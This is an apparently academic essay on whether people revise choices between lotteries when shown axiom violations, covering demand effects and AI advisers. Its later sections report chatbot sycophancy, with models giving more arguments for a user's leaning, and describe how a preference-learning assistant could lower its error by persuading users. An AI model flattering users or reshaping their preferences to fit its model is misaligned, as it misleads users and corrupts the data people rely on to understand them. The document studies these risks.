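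| Response to a conflict | Independence (471 conflicts) | Its opposite (216 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed gambles to fit the rule | 31% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 24% | 22% |
| Left the conflict | 40% | 41% |
| Other changes | 5% | 6% |

The second column suggests that people change their choices to fit a rule with nothing to recommend it just as often as they do to fit the axiom. A developer who saw only the first column would miss this and might think the axiom had persuaded nearly a third of the people who broke it. Online participants pay less attention than people in a laboratory, and careless clicking would make the columns more alike. Even so, these figures are not evidence that people corrected their gambles because they found independence convincing.

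The people who complied with the independence axiom, by changing their gambles to fit it, did not seem to be the ones who thought hardest. Participants took a test of questions with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average complied 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time, while those who scored above average did the two about equally often (27% and 30%). People who complied also made their first click after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that these are only correlations and that a quick answer can be a sign of a strong preference. But the results are equally consistent with people accepting a suggestion to save themselves trouble.

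Bayle and colleagues next ran an online experiment with a new sample of 451 people, which tested only the axiom about irrelevant alternatives. People who had selected the axiom and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The same calculation on the original laboratory data gives 71% and 17%. People again corrected a larger share of violations for the axiom than for the opposite rule, but this time they left most violations of even this simple axiom uncorrected. The online experiment also used different prizes for most of the problems, so the move online may not fully explain the drop.

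In the new sample, 78% selected the axiom and 51% selected its opposite, so at least 29% selected both, even though the two rules always lead to conflicting choices. These people probably misunderstood one of the rules or didn't much mind which one was used to choose for them. An assistant that asked only about the axiom would have recorded them as supporters.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who break independence mostly reject it, whereas people who break transitivity have usually made a mistake. They also suggest that people correct violations of simple axioms but fail to recognise violations of complicated ones. A better explanation of independence would change people's choices if they cannot see that they have broken it, but not if they reject it. Revision rates alone are not enough to tell which is the case, and the dominance problems show that people can leave an obvious error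 uncorrected.

### From "rule" to "choice assistant"

The third experiment comes from Germany. Herweg and colleagues kept the three stages but thought that several details of the original had made the axioms look too good. They tested 349 people in Bonn on dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence, leaving out independence and irrelevant alternatives, and made these changes:

- They removed the opposite and meaningless rules, since sensible rules may look better beside absurd ones.
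- They called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a "rule". They worried that German students would feel obliged to follow a rule, as if it were a regulation.
- They did not tell people that their choices were inconsistent with the axiom. They showed what each person had chosen and what the assistant would have chosen, and left her to draw the conclusion.
- They let everyone revise, including people who had turned the axiom down or had never broken it.
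- They put all the choices that concerned one axiom together, so that someone who had broken it twice could see both violations before deciding.

They also chose gambles where people might have a reason to violate an axiom. Their problems for branch independence resemble Allais's. In one pair, a person first chooses between €15 for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of €15, a 30% chance of €24 and a 20% chance of nothing. Both options contain a 50% chance of €15. The second choice removes that shared chance from both, leaving a 50% chance of €15 or a 30% chance of €24. Someone who takes the certain €15 and then the chance of €24 makes the same choices as Allais's prudent person, for much smaller stakes.

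With these changes, average endorsement of the axioms was 61%, ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence, which 82% of the American subjects had accepted. But the two experiments did not always present the same principle. For example, Herweg and colleagues explained branch independence without mixtures, and their version of consistency covered gambles with equal probabilities whose prizes fell on different numbers. Only transitivity was shown with the same picture in both experiments, and its endorsement fell from 83% to 68%. That 15-point fall better indicates how much the new wording and setting mattered than the larger fall for branch independence, although the two groups also differed in country and language.

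The researchers called a violation a mistake if the person changed her gambles to comply and endorsed the axiom at the end, and intentional if she kept breaking the axiom and did not endorse it at the end. They classed all other violations as unclear, such as when someone endorsed an axiom throughout but kept breaking it. The main analysis covered 237 people and four axioms, or 948 cases, and a quarter of these were clear violations. About 70% of the clear violations were intentional and the rest were mistakes. For branch independence, the axiom closest to the Allais problems, 91% were intentional.

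Herweg and colleagues conclude that many people reject the axioms on purpose, which appears to reverse the earlier finding. Their design does give people better opportunities to show this, but its definition of "intentional" is easier to meet than it sounds. Someone who declines an axiom, breaks it and then clicks through the last stage without changing anything counts as an intentional violator, even if she declined the axiom because she did not understand it and left her gambles alone because she was tired. Her violation would count as a mistake only if she went back and changed something.

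The researchers considered tiredness as an explanation, but they argue that the intentional group was not simply inactive, because people changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of the intentional cases and in only 3% of the mistakes. This is a fair point about the 29%. In the other 71%, people declined the axiom at both the start and the end, and the experiment cannot distinguish firm rejection from indifference.

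### Who counts, and what the display does

Herweg and colleagues checked two of their changes separately. First, they repeated the analysis with only people who had endorsed the axiom at the start, as the American study had done. Second, they gave another 112 people the same problems in the American study's display, a plain list of prizes and probabilities. Their own main displays also showed which random numbers led to which prizes, so people could see what each gamble would pay on the same draw.

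The table shows what share of the clear violations were intentional. The last column gives a rough equivalent from the American experiment, the share of resolved conflicts in which people dropped the axiom instead of changing their gambles.

| Axiom | Everyone, main displays | Everyone, plain list | Initial endorsers only, main displays | Nielsen and Rehbeck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | No violations | 13% | 42% |
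| Transitivity | 73% | 83% | 43–45% | 7% |
| Consistency | 75% | 71% | 43–45% | 0% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 87% | 63% | 0% |

Leaving out people who had not endorsed an axiom lowered the share of violations that were intentional by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. For transitivity and consistency, this turned a clear majority of intentional violations into a roughly even split, even though participants' behaviour had not changed.

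Either way of counting can be right, depending on the question. To find out whether people follow principles they accept, a study should count only those who accept them. The result should not be reported as evidence that the axioms are a good standard for people in general, because that question also requires counting the people who rejected them.

This difference in counting does not explain the whole gap. In the last two columns, both groups had endorsed the axiom and then broken it, yet the results still differ widely for every axiom. The Germans were far more willing than the Americans to drop transitivity, consistency and branch independence, but less willing to drop dominance. The American figures for branch independence are rough because they come from just 22 conflicts. The remaining gap must come from the wording, the missing opposite rules, the grouped revisions, the gambles, the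 participants or chance. Herweg and colleagues changed most of these together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

The change of display had little effect on the intentional share for transitivity, consistency and branch independence. The shares moved by 4 to 10 points, and not all in the same direction. It had a dramatic effect, though, on whether people broke dominance in the first place. One of the dominance problems looked like this in the main display, with the probabilities along the top:

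| Gamble | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

A person who looks at the last column may worry about taking the first gamble and then learning that she missed €30. In the plain list, the first gamble offers a 38% chance of nothing, a 42% chance of €9 and a 20% chance of €30, while the second offers chances of 42%, 38% and 20% of the same amounts. Here the first is plainly better, because it replaces a 4% chance of nothing with a 4% chance of €9. With the main displays, 52% of people chose the worse gamble in at least one of the two dominance problems, but nobody did with the plain list.

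The plain list therefore prevented every violation in these problems, although the same kind of list had led the American subjects to choose $16 over $3. A developer cannot treat one display as neutral and use it everywhere, because its effect depends on the gambles. The display also determines which conflicts an assistant will notice. The assistant may explain dominance to someone who has seen the column with the missed €30 and ask them to choose again, but it will have nothing to ask someone who has seen only the plain list.

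### Two versions of one problem, side by side

An experimenter can also avoid stating any axiom. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed 596 Cornell students two versions of the same problem together and asked whether their answers should match. The students imagined investing for retirement. At 35 they could choose a safe plan or a risky one. At 50, after the risky plan had gone well or badly, they would choose between a cautious option and a bold one.

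The same plans can appear as a full decision tree, one branch of it, a two-step lottery, or a single list of final incomes. Benjamin and colleagues used seven such formats, ordered so that each differed from the next in one respect. Each neighbouring pair tested a small principle, for example that a two-step lottery is worth the same as a one-step lottery with the same final chances. Together with transitivity and two technical assumptions, the six principles are equivalent to expected utility theory for choices over time. The students could therefore consider independence in easy pieces, without having to understand a general statement about mixtures.

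The format had a large effect on first answers. In one problem, 25% of students chose a particular option when they saw the lottery in two steps, and 43% chose it when they saw the lottery in one step.

The computer then showed each student her conflicting answers and asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. If she thought the choices should be the same, she picked the one that better represented her preference. She could also keep both answers or reverse both. Students whose choices were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) could rank the options or refuse to.

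Of the 596 students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the whole procedure. They brought conflicting answers into line 46% of the time. Over the two sessions, conflicts between formats fell from 22% to 8% of the possible number, and circular choices fell from 38% to 5%. The money was imaginary, so nobody changed their answers to earn more.

When students were also asked about pairs of answers that already matched, they changed only 1.9% of them. This shows that people don't change their choices just because they are asked about them. It does not show that the students felt no pressure to be consistent, because such pressure would also have led them to leave matching pairs alone. When two answers conflicted, the prompt read "in one question you chose" one option, "but in another question you chose" the other. Benjamin and colleagues later decided that "but" hinted at an error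 and recommended "and". The options also had the same letters in every format, so students may have been able to infer which answers were supposed to match.

Students broke one principle 14% of the time at both the start and the end. Under this principle, a sure option that a person turned down earlier should not affect what she chooses later. If the procedure had simply reduced every inconsistency, this rate should have fallen too, so the students were probably judging the cases to some extent and not just making their answers consistent.

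People can give answers that are consistent with each other without giving the same answers later. If reconsidering helps people find out what they want, their final choices in the first session should agree with their final choices in the second, a few weeks later. Agreement between the sessions was 68% for the first answers and 72% for the revised ones. Benjamin and colleagues take this rise, which is larger than chance would produce, as evidence that the students were moving towards stable preferences. But agreement rose by only four points, whereas conflicts within the sessions fell by well over half. Many students faced different amounts of money the second time, which explains part of the disagreement, but even among those who faced the same amounts, agreement rose only from about 73% to 78%.

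The students' explanations for revising their choices were also divided. They said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time they picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the principles, on the view that students who gave the second answer had come to understand their preferences better. Read literally, though, that answer describes a change in what the student wants rather than a better understanding of it.

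When students revised their answers, they also moved on average towards the riskier option. In a statistical model that separates preferences from random errors, however, their typical degree of caution stayed about the same and the errors shrank. According to that model, most students had been willing to take risks from the start, and some of their early cautious answers were errors. A simpler learning system that treated every answer as a true preference would estimate that its users had become more willing to take risks.

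Benjamin and colleagues had hoped to find one format that predicted what people would choose on reflection. A financial adviser could then have used that format and skipped the long procedure. None of the seven formats did, and students did not tend to revise towards the answers they had given in the simpler formats.

Showing people both descriptions does not avoid framing effects either. Benjamin and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which people saw a gamble described in terms of lives saved, lives lost, or both. When people saw both descriptions, the share who took the risk was between the shares for each description alone. One study treated this middle figure as the unadulterated preference. The other concluded, more cautiously, that when a person's decision changes with the description, the data do not show which decision reflects what she really wants.

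### What an AI interface has to decide

Suppose an assistant notices that a user's Allais answers, S and R′, violate the sure-thing principle. It can state the principle and ask whether she accepts it, or show her the two problems side by side without mentioning a principle. She may accept a general principle because it is simple, which is Benjamin and colleagues' objection to the American experiment, and see a reason to break it only when she looks at a particular gamble. If the assistant does state the principle, how easily she can refuse it depends on whether it is called a "rule", an "axiom" or a "suggestion".

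The AI also has to choose how to display the gambles. It could use Savage's lottery tickets, a list of probabilities, or a sentence describing what the user would miss if a particular ticket came up, and all three would be accurate. It must also decide whether to show only the choices that conflict, and whether to show them one at a time. A user who has given the Allais answers five times might regard each as a slip if she sees them separately, but as a settled policy if she sees them together. Researchers have not compared these two arrangements with everything else held fixed.

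The response buttons also matter. In the American laboratory, people kept their original answers if they did nothing, while the online version made everyone choose between "My original lottery choices" and "Choices that the rule would make for me". The online format makes it easier to correct an error, but also easier to let the rule decide. Nielsen and Rehbeck found no significant difference between the two versions, but they compared different groups of people and did not set out to test the buttons.

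Whether people seem to accept an axiom also depends on how their answers are counted. In the online experiment on independence, people changed their gambles to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts. Leaving out the conflicts they did not resolve raises that share to 56%. At the end, they still had the axiom selected at least 71% of the time, and they still had the gambles that broke it at least 64% of the time. An assistant could therefore report with equal accuracy that most of these users accept independence or that most of them stand by choices that violate it, depending on whether it treats every rule left selected as an instruction or every unchanged answer as a confirmed preference.

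Finally, the assistant must decide when to stop asking. People tire of these questions. In a version of the American experiment with more conflicts per person, subjects left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last. The Cornell students, by contrast, kept removing conflicts through repeated rounds, but some had come back when the students returned weeks later. If an assistant stops as soon as the answers are consistent, the user will always seem to obey the axioms at that point, even though asking again a month later might reveal conflicts.

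A developer may make few of these decisions deliberately. If a language model writes a new explanation for each user, it may vary in whether it calls the principle a rule or an idea, shows probabilities as drawings of tickets or lists of percentages, and writes "but" or "and". Unless the system saves the full exchange along with the revised choice, nobody can later work out how much of the difference between two users' choices came from the users themselves.

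## Who gives the argument: experimenters, experts and AI advisers

Participants in an experiment usually know who is presenting an argument to them. When a researcher shows a participant that two of her answers conflict and asks whether she would like to change one, she may reasonably suspect that the researcher thinks she should. If she does change one, it is hard to tell whether she saw a reason to change it or was doing what she thought the researcher wanted.

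Economists call it a demand effect when people change their behaviour to suit what the experimenter or adviser seems to want. Revisions made for this reason are weak evidence for or against an axiom, and poor data for a system learning people's preferences.

### How researchers look for demand effects

In *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments* (2010), Daniel Zizzo distinguishes social demand effects, in which people want the experimenter's approval, from purely cognitive ones, in which they treat the experimenter's behaviour as a clue to what the task requires. A pupil whose teacher asks "Are you sure?" may take the question as a hint and change her answer without caring what the teacher thinks of her. Cognitive effects are harder to separate from learning, because the hint may also lead her to look again and find a real mistake.

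Researchers can check whether people change answers that already match, and they can also ask about motives. The Cornell retirement experiment did both. Students could explain a decision by picking "I chose how I thought the experimenters wanted me to choose." They picked it for 1% of the conflicts they corrected and 3% of the conflicts they left alone. If a wish to please had driven the corrections, one would expect the higher figure for the corrected conflicts. Benjamin and colleagues are right to put little weight on these answers, because people who are eager to please are unlikely to admit it, and people who follow a cue without noticing can't report it.

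The researchers also tried to reduce the pressure before the choices began. They had students read about a game-show winner who preferred the first prize to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More than half of the students said they could imagine feeling that way about some choices. By using this story, the researchers signaled that they did not disapprove of circular preferences, though nobody measured whether students took it that way.

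A more direct method is to create the demand on purpose. For *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth told some participants that the researchers expected them to do more of something than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. The difference between the two groups, which shows how much a hint can change people's responses, averaged 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) across 11 common tasks. This effect is modest, but a written argument for changing one's answer is a much more obvious hint than a sentence about what researchers expect.

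### The dispute over the axiom experiments

Benjamin and colleagues think demand effects are inherent in every experiment that helps people see how they have broken an axiom. They credit Slovic and Tversky with clearly stating the difficulty, which is that the more an experimenter does to make people understand an axiom and its appeal, the clearer it becomes which answer the experimenter favours.

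Benjamin and colleagues' sharpest criticism is of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. They object that a simple rule is easy to accept, and that nothing on the screen gave the case for breaking it, such as the regret a person would feel after passing up a sure fortune and winning nothing. The opposite rules gave nobody a good reason to reject the axiom either. They therefore suspect that the design left only the pressure towards the axioms.

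Nielsen and Rehbeck thought that letting people advise themselves reduced demand effects. Self-advice probably does weaken the wish to please the experimenter, but it does less to reduce cognitive demand effects. The computer still determined which conflicts people saw, and a person can infer that a conflict is worth fixing because it was displayed.

An experiment that pushes participants in a known direction can still be informative. If it pushes them only towards the axioms, the violations that persist are better evidence of their preferences than the corrections are. This is why Benjamin and colleagues take seriously the one principle that their students violated as often at the end as at the start.

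The same suspicion applies to Humphrey and Kruse, who gave each subject a written argument against her own choices. They introduced the argument on screen as the way some economists would interpret her behaviour, and told her that she had no obligation to do as the economists suggested and that there were no right or wrong answers. Her choices were also for real money, which gave her a reason to choose what she wanted. They concede that payment may not remove demand effects completely, and offer two further pieces of evidence.

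First, subjects did not follow both arguments equally often. Of the people who read Savage's argument, 53% switched to obeying the sure-thing principle. Of those who read Allais's, 36% switched to his answers. Humphrey and Kruse argue that the two rates should have been the same if people had switched only to go along with whatever they read.

This is evidence against pure obedience, but it is compatible with considerable deference. Suppose that a share d of each group follows any argument, and that the others switch only if the argument persuades them or they change their minds unprompted. Among these others, let s be the share who switch after Savage's argument and a the share who switch after Allais's.

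1. For Savage's argument, d + (1 − d)s = 0.53.
2. For Allais's argument, d + (1 − d)a = 0.36.
3. Since a cannot be negative, d can be anything from 0 to 0.36.

If nobody defers, s is 53% and a is 36%. If three people in ten defer, s is 33% and a is 8%. Both versions fit the data perfectly, but in the second, most of the people who moved to Allais's answers did so because they deferred to an argument.

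The comparison also involves different kinds of people. The 53% includes those who began at RS′, which neither argument defends and which some may have chosen by mistake. Without them the rate is 48%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 48% and 36% about one time in five.

The second piece of evidence comes from Kruse's doctoral thesis, *Three experimental investigations of individual decision-making behaviour* (2022), where reading both arguments instead of one made no difference to whether people switched. Two opposing arguments don't clearly show what the experimenter wants, so people who switch to please the experimenter should have switched less often after reading both.

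This result is awkward both for the view that deference explains most revisions and for the view that arguments do. Subjects who read both arguments saw a defence of their own choices that the other group never saw. If such defences persuade people, these subjects should have been more likely to keep their choices. One explanation is that people already know the reasons for their choices and learn nothing from reading them. Another is that many people switch because they take the invitation to choose again as a hint, which both groups received.

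Humphrey and Kruse also point out that an authority's influence is sometimes what a researcher should study, as with government nudges, which are changes in how officials present options to encourage a particular choice. This matters more for AI than either of the previous points. Deference distorts the results when a researcher is testing an axiom, but anyone who wants to know what will happen when millions of people discuss their choices with an AI adviser has to take it into account.

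### What language models choose for themselves

If nobody tells an AI adviser which argument to give, one might expect it to recommend the option it would choose itself. Several researchers have therefore given language models the kinds of gambles that psychologists give to people.

In the largest of these comparisons, *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same pairs of gambles to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. They compared both with an imaginary agent that always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through mathematical problems, closely matched the imaginary agent, with correlations from 0.86 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match in the pattern of choices. Leading conversational models, which lack that training, had correlations below 0.5.

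The human correlation was just 0.14, though Ge and colleagues chose gambles on which people tend to depart from the benchmark. Neither group of models resembled people much. The closest match to people was Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.42.

Maximising average payoff is stricter than obeying expected utility theory, which allows any attitude to risk as long as it is consistent. In Allais's problems, R pays $695,000 on average and S pays $500,000, while R′ pays $250,000 and S′ pays $55,000, so an adviser that went by average payoff would recommend R and R′. That pair obeys the sure-thing principle, but Savage settled on the opposite pair, S and S′. If someone chose S and R′, the adviser would agree with Savage that one of the choices should change, but it would try to talk her out of S, the certain $500,000 that Savage decided to keep.

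The conversational models were less predictable. Their choices depended heavily on which gamble came first and on whether the outcomes were worded as gains or losses, and this wording affected them more than it affected the human participants. Models of both kinds were typically closest to the payoff-maximising agent when they had to justify their choice in one sentence, and further from it when they gave no reason or a mathematical one. Two users who listed the same options in a different order could therefore get different advice from the same conversational model, and adding "explain briefly" might change the advice again.

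Models also differ in how much risk they take. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, had five models and 120 people play a betting game. Players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, guessed the colour of the box that hid a coin, and staked part of their points on the guess. People staked about a quarter of their points when the boxes were split six to four, and much more as the odds improved.

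OpenAI's o4-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever the odds. Their total scores came closest to those of a strategy Li and colleagues had designed to maximise expected utility. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro typically staked less than 30% and scored worse than the human players. Companies have since released much newer models, so the rankings are out of date, but differences like these would matter if advisers passed on their own attitudes to risk. One adviser could make a user consistent by making her bolder, and another by making her more cautious.

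### Advice that follows the user's leaning

A model's own choice imperfectly predicts the advice it will give someone else, because language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The fullest evidence on how sycophancy affects decisions comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), a study of 1,510 American adults recruited online in March 2026.

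Each person made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30 that economists often study. They included splitting money with a stranger, investing, forecasting a company's earnings and estimating a tax bill. For each decision, the person first read the problem and said which way she was leaning. Then one of three things happened, at random:

- She went straight to her final decision without a chat.
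- She discussed the problem for about three minutes with a chatbot whose instructions imitated the style of an ordinary assistant.
- She discussed it with the same chatbot under one extra instruction, which was to help her feel confident in her leaning and her reasons.

The chats ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the opening message to the chatbot included which way the participant leaned. Another language model read all 10,019 conversations and recorded which of 201 listed considerations the chatbot had raised. Human raters who checked a sample agreed with the model's labels 79% of the time and with one another 73% of the time.

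The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Of 249 researchers who read a description of the study, 82% predicted that the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions would move further apart, but they moved closer together.

| Change compared with no chat, in standard deviations | Ordinary chatbot | Extra-flattering chatbot |
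|---|---|---|
| Choices of people leaning towards the higher answer | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Choices of people leaning towards the lower answer | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between the two groups' confidence in the higher answer | −0.07 | +0.12 |

Without a chat, the two groups' choices were about one standard deviation apart, so the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth. The extra instruction raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77% and removed nearly all of this narrowing, but it did not make the gap wider than it was without a chat.

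After talking to the flattering chatbot, people on each side were surer that the right answer lay on their side, even though their choices had hardly changed. A learner that used only choices would not detect this. If it instead weighted users' answers by how sure they said they were, it would count the effect of the chatbot's encouragement as strength of feeling.

The pattern of support extends beyond the two models in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including several released in 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. Most were somewhat less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and one-sidedness had not increased since 2024.

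For someone with the Allais pattern, the argument an assistant gives by default may therefore depend on how she opens the conversation. If she writes that she has chosen S and R′ and feels comfortable with both, a typical assistant will probably agree with her and say more about the value of certainty. If she writes that she is worried about having contradicted herself, it will probably agree with that worry and say more in favor of the sure-thing principle. If the assistant raises the conflict before she has expressed any view, it has no view of hers to agree with, and its own attitude to risk may then matter more.

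### Which of the decisions involved lotteries

Conlon and Schwardmann classed seven of the 30 decisions as involving risk. Most of these also involve other considerations, as in deciding how much stock a shop should order or how much water a farmer should save for a dry autumn. Only two are plain lottery valuations. In one, people stated the smallest sure payment they would accept for a ticket with a 50% chance of winning $3. In the other, they stated what chance of winning $3 they would value the same as a sure 30 cents.

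The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.09 standard deviations on the seven risky decisions and by 0.16 on the others. The 0.09 estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or equal to the effect on the other decisions.

We also can't tell from the pooled figure whether the chatbot made people bolder. In the first lottery question, a higher answer means more appetite for risk, because the person wants more money before she will give up her ticket. In the second, it means less, because she wants better odds before she will gamble. If the chatbot made everybody more cautious, answers to the first question would fall and answers to the second would rise, and these changes would offset each other in the average.

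Neither question tests an axiom, because a person can break the sure-thing principle only across two related choices, and each question poses just one. The considerations that the researchers listed for the two questions include peace of mind from a guaranteed outcome, a high tolerance for risk and the size of the possible win. These are appeals to taste, and the first is close to Allais's own defence of S. The lists contain nothing like Savage's argument, which applies only when someone compares one choice with another.

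### Better information or a shared push

Conlon and Schwardmann think that choices converged mainly because the chatbot told people useful things. On the seven decisions with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Choices also converged more when the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. They did not converge more after longer chats, which suggests that extra time to think was not the cause.

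They use a small model to explain how biased advice could still inform people. Two users start with estimates of the best answer that differ by D. The chatbot has a noisy estimate, m, and shifts it by f towards whichever side the user favours. Each user expects some flattery, e, and subtracts it from the chatbot's answer. She then takes a weighted average of this corrected answer and her starting estimate, giving the corrected answer a weight w between 0 and 1.

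1. The user with the higher estimate ends at (1 − w) times her starting estimate, plus w(m + f − e).
2. The user with the lower estimate ends at (1 − w) times hers, plus w(m − f + e).
3. The new distance is (1 − w)D + 2w(f − e), so the distance has changed by w[2(f − e) − D].

If the chatbot flatters people exactly as much as they expect, f equals e and the distance shrinks by wD. The distance grows only if the unexpected part of the flattery is more than half the original distance. This fits the findings that extra flattery weakened the convergence and that people who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than others, since they may have learned how much praise to ignore. But regular users may simply trust AI more, which would mean a larger w in the model and produce the same result.

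The model assumes that the chatbot's estimate is right on average. If the estimate is instead always too high by some amount k, perhaps because the chatbot favours bold choices or a particular axiom, both users end up higher by wk. This term appears in the first two lines and cancels in the third, so the distance shrinks by as much as before. Users would therefore converge whether the chatbot informed them or pushed everyone towards its own opinion.

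For questions with a correct answer, the smaller errors show that information was at least partly responsible for the change in people's answers. Answers to questions of taste, such as how much a lottery ticket is worth to someone, can't be checked this way. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that people also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. But confidence on these questions rose by 0.13 standard deviations after the ordinary chatbot and by 0.20 after the flattering one, which conveyed fewer facts. Since flattery can raise confidence, the increase is weak evidence that people understood themselves better.

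Some of the conversations they reproduce suggest a third possibility. One participant had to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund and was leaning towards savings. The chatbot asked how a 15% fall would feel, then suggested an 80/20 split. The participant said that sounded a lot better and put exactly $200 in the fund. Another was thinking of putting little of a $3 allowance into a shared pot. The chatbot proposed 40–50% as a middle ground, and the participant gave $1.61.

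A chatbot that proposes a compromise to everyone will bring opposite-leaning users together without giving either of them any information. These are two conversations out of ten thousand, and nobody has counted how often this happened. The revised choices are better data for a learner if good information changed them, but if the cause was a shared push or a habit of proposing compromises, they are more alike and partly the chatbot's own. A developer could easily mistake more similar, less noisy preferences for progress.

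### Open and covert persuasion

The chatbots in that experiment were not instructed to change anyone's mind, but an AI that tries to can be very effective. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter here because people who only want to seem agreeable have to give up money to do so, which they don't when answering a survey.

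Covert persuasion seems to change opinions much less than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 people whose chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

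This eases the fear that an assistant could remake a person's preferences through small remarks she never notices. It is less reassuring about guided reflection, which resembles the open conversation in that the assistant names a specific conflict, presents a case and asks for a decision on the spot.

Some of the difference between 1 and 21 points could be a demand effect. People in an openly persuasive conversation know which view the chatbot is promoting, while those who hear an occasional contrary remark may not realise that it is promoting one. But the open conversation was also more concentrated and its topic harder to ignore, so the comparison cannot show how much of the 20-point difference was deference. Political opinions also differ from choices between lotteries. People come to politics with loyalties and years of argument behind them, whereas few have a settled view about tickets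 12 to 100. The lottery choice may therefore be easier to change, though this is a guess.

### Whether the adviser's label matters

An experimenter can isolate the effect of who gives advice by keeping the advice the same and changing its stated source. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore did this in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Laypeople estimated quantities, or forecast things such as the popularity of songs, and then received numerical advice. They followed it more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

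The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting experience. The first exception is the one relevant to reflection, because someone reconsidering S and R′ is weighing an adviser's view against a choice she has already made.

For *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues gave 1,572 people advice written by other people or by GPT-2, an early language model, before a task in which they could lie for profit. Advice that encouraged lying made people lie more, whether a person or the model had written it, and even when they were told which. Those participants had a financial motive to accept the advice, so they may not have cared much about its origin.

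Both results leave the Allais case open. A user might defer to an AI about the sure-thing principle because she assumes it is good at probability, as Logg and colleagues' participants seem to have assumed about algorithms. But Savage and Allais agreed on every number, so their dispute is not about calculation. A user who trusts the AI's mathematical skill may therefore give it authority over a question that mathematics does not settle, and she may not notice.

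No experiment appears to have had an AI argue for the sure-thing principle, or any other axiom, and then measured how people revised their choices between lotteries. Humphrey and Kruse measured such revisions, but they presented the arguments in a fixed text attributed on screen to economists. Conlon and Schwardmann used live AI advice, but on single gambles that no axiom connects. Any estimate of how many people an AI adviser would persuade to accept Savage's view, or Allais's, is for now an extrapolation from one of these experiments to the other.

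## Why a system that learns from revised choices gains by persuading

A financial adviser explains the options, hears the client's decision and carries it out. An assistant that learns preferences also keeps the decision as data, and its developer judges it partly by how well it can account for such decisions. The assistant can improve on that measure either by understanding the user better or by persuading her to make choices it can already account for.

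### How the loop works

Suppose a user has chosen S and R′, and her assistant raises the conflict.

1. The assistant picks an argument and shows it to her.
2. She revises her choices or keeps them.
3. The assistant fits a utility function to the choices she ends up with.
4. It uses that function to make decisions for her, to spot later choices that look like mistakes, and to pick what to say about them.

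The loop then repeats, because the fitted model influences the choices it next learns from. Most statistical methods assume instead that the data would be the same whichever model was fitted. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) raises this problem for AI assistants in general. A user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so her repeated choices are not necessarily evidence of a fixed, independent preference. This feedback doesn't always escalate, because her other experiences can weaken it.

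The loop can begin before the assistant argues for anything. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Few people have a settled view about lotteries like these, so asking a user to choose may help create the preference that the assistant records.

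### How a learner scores an Allais answer

People sometimes choose an option they don't prefer, so learners usually treat choice as a matter of probability. In the standard model, the chance that a person picks option X over option Y is a logistic function of the difference in utility:

P(X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(X) − U(Y))))

Here U is expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person follows her preferences. If β times the difference in U is 0, she picks each option half the time. If the product is 1, she picks X 73% of the time, and if it is 3, 95% of the time. This is the two-option case of the Boltzmann rule, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues use in their work on people who are still learning what they like.

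The learner fits utilities to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. The usual measure of error is log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the choice she made. A choice assigned a 95% probability adds 0.05 to the loss, one assigned 50% adds 0.69, and one assigned 5% adds 3.00.

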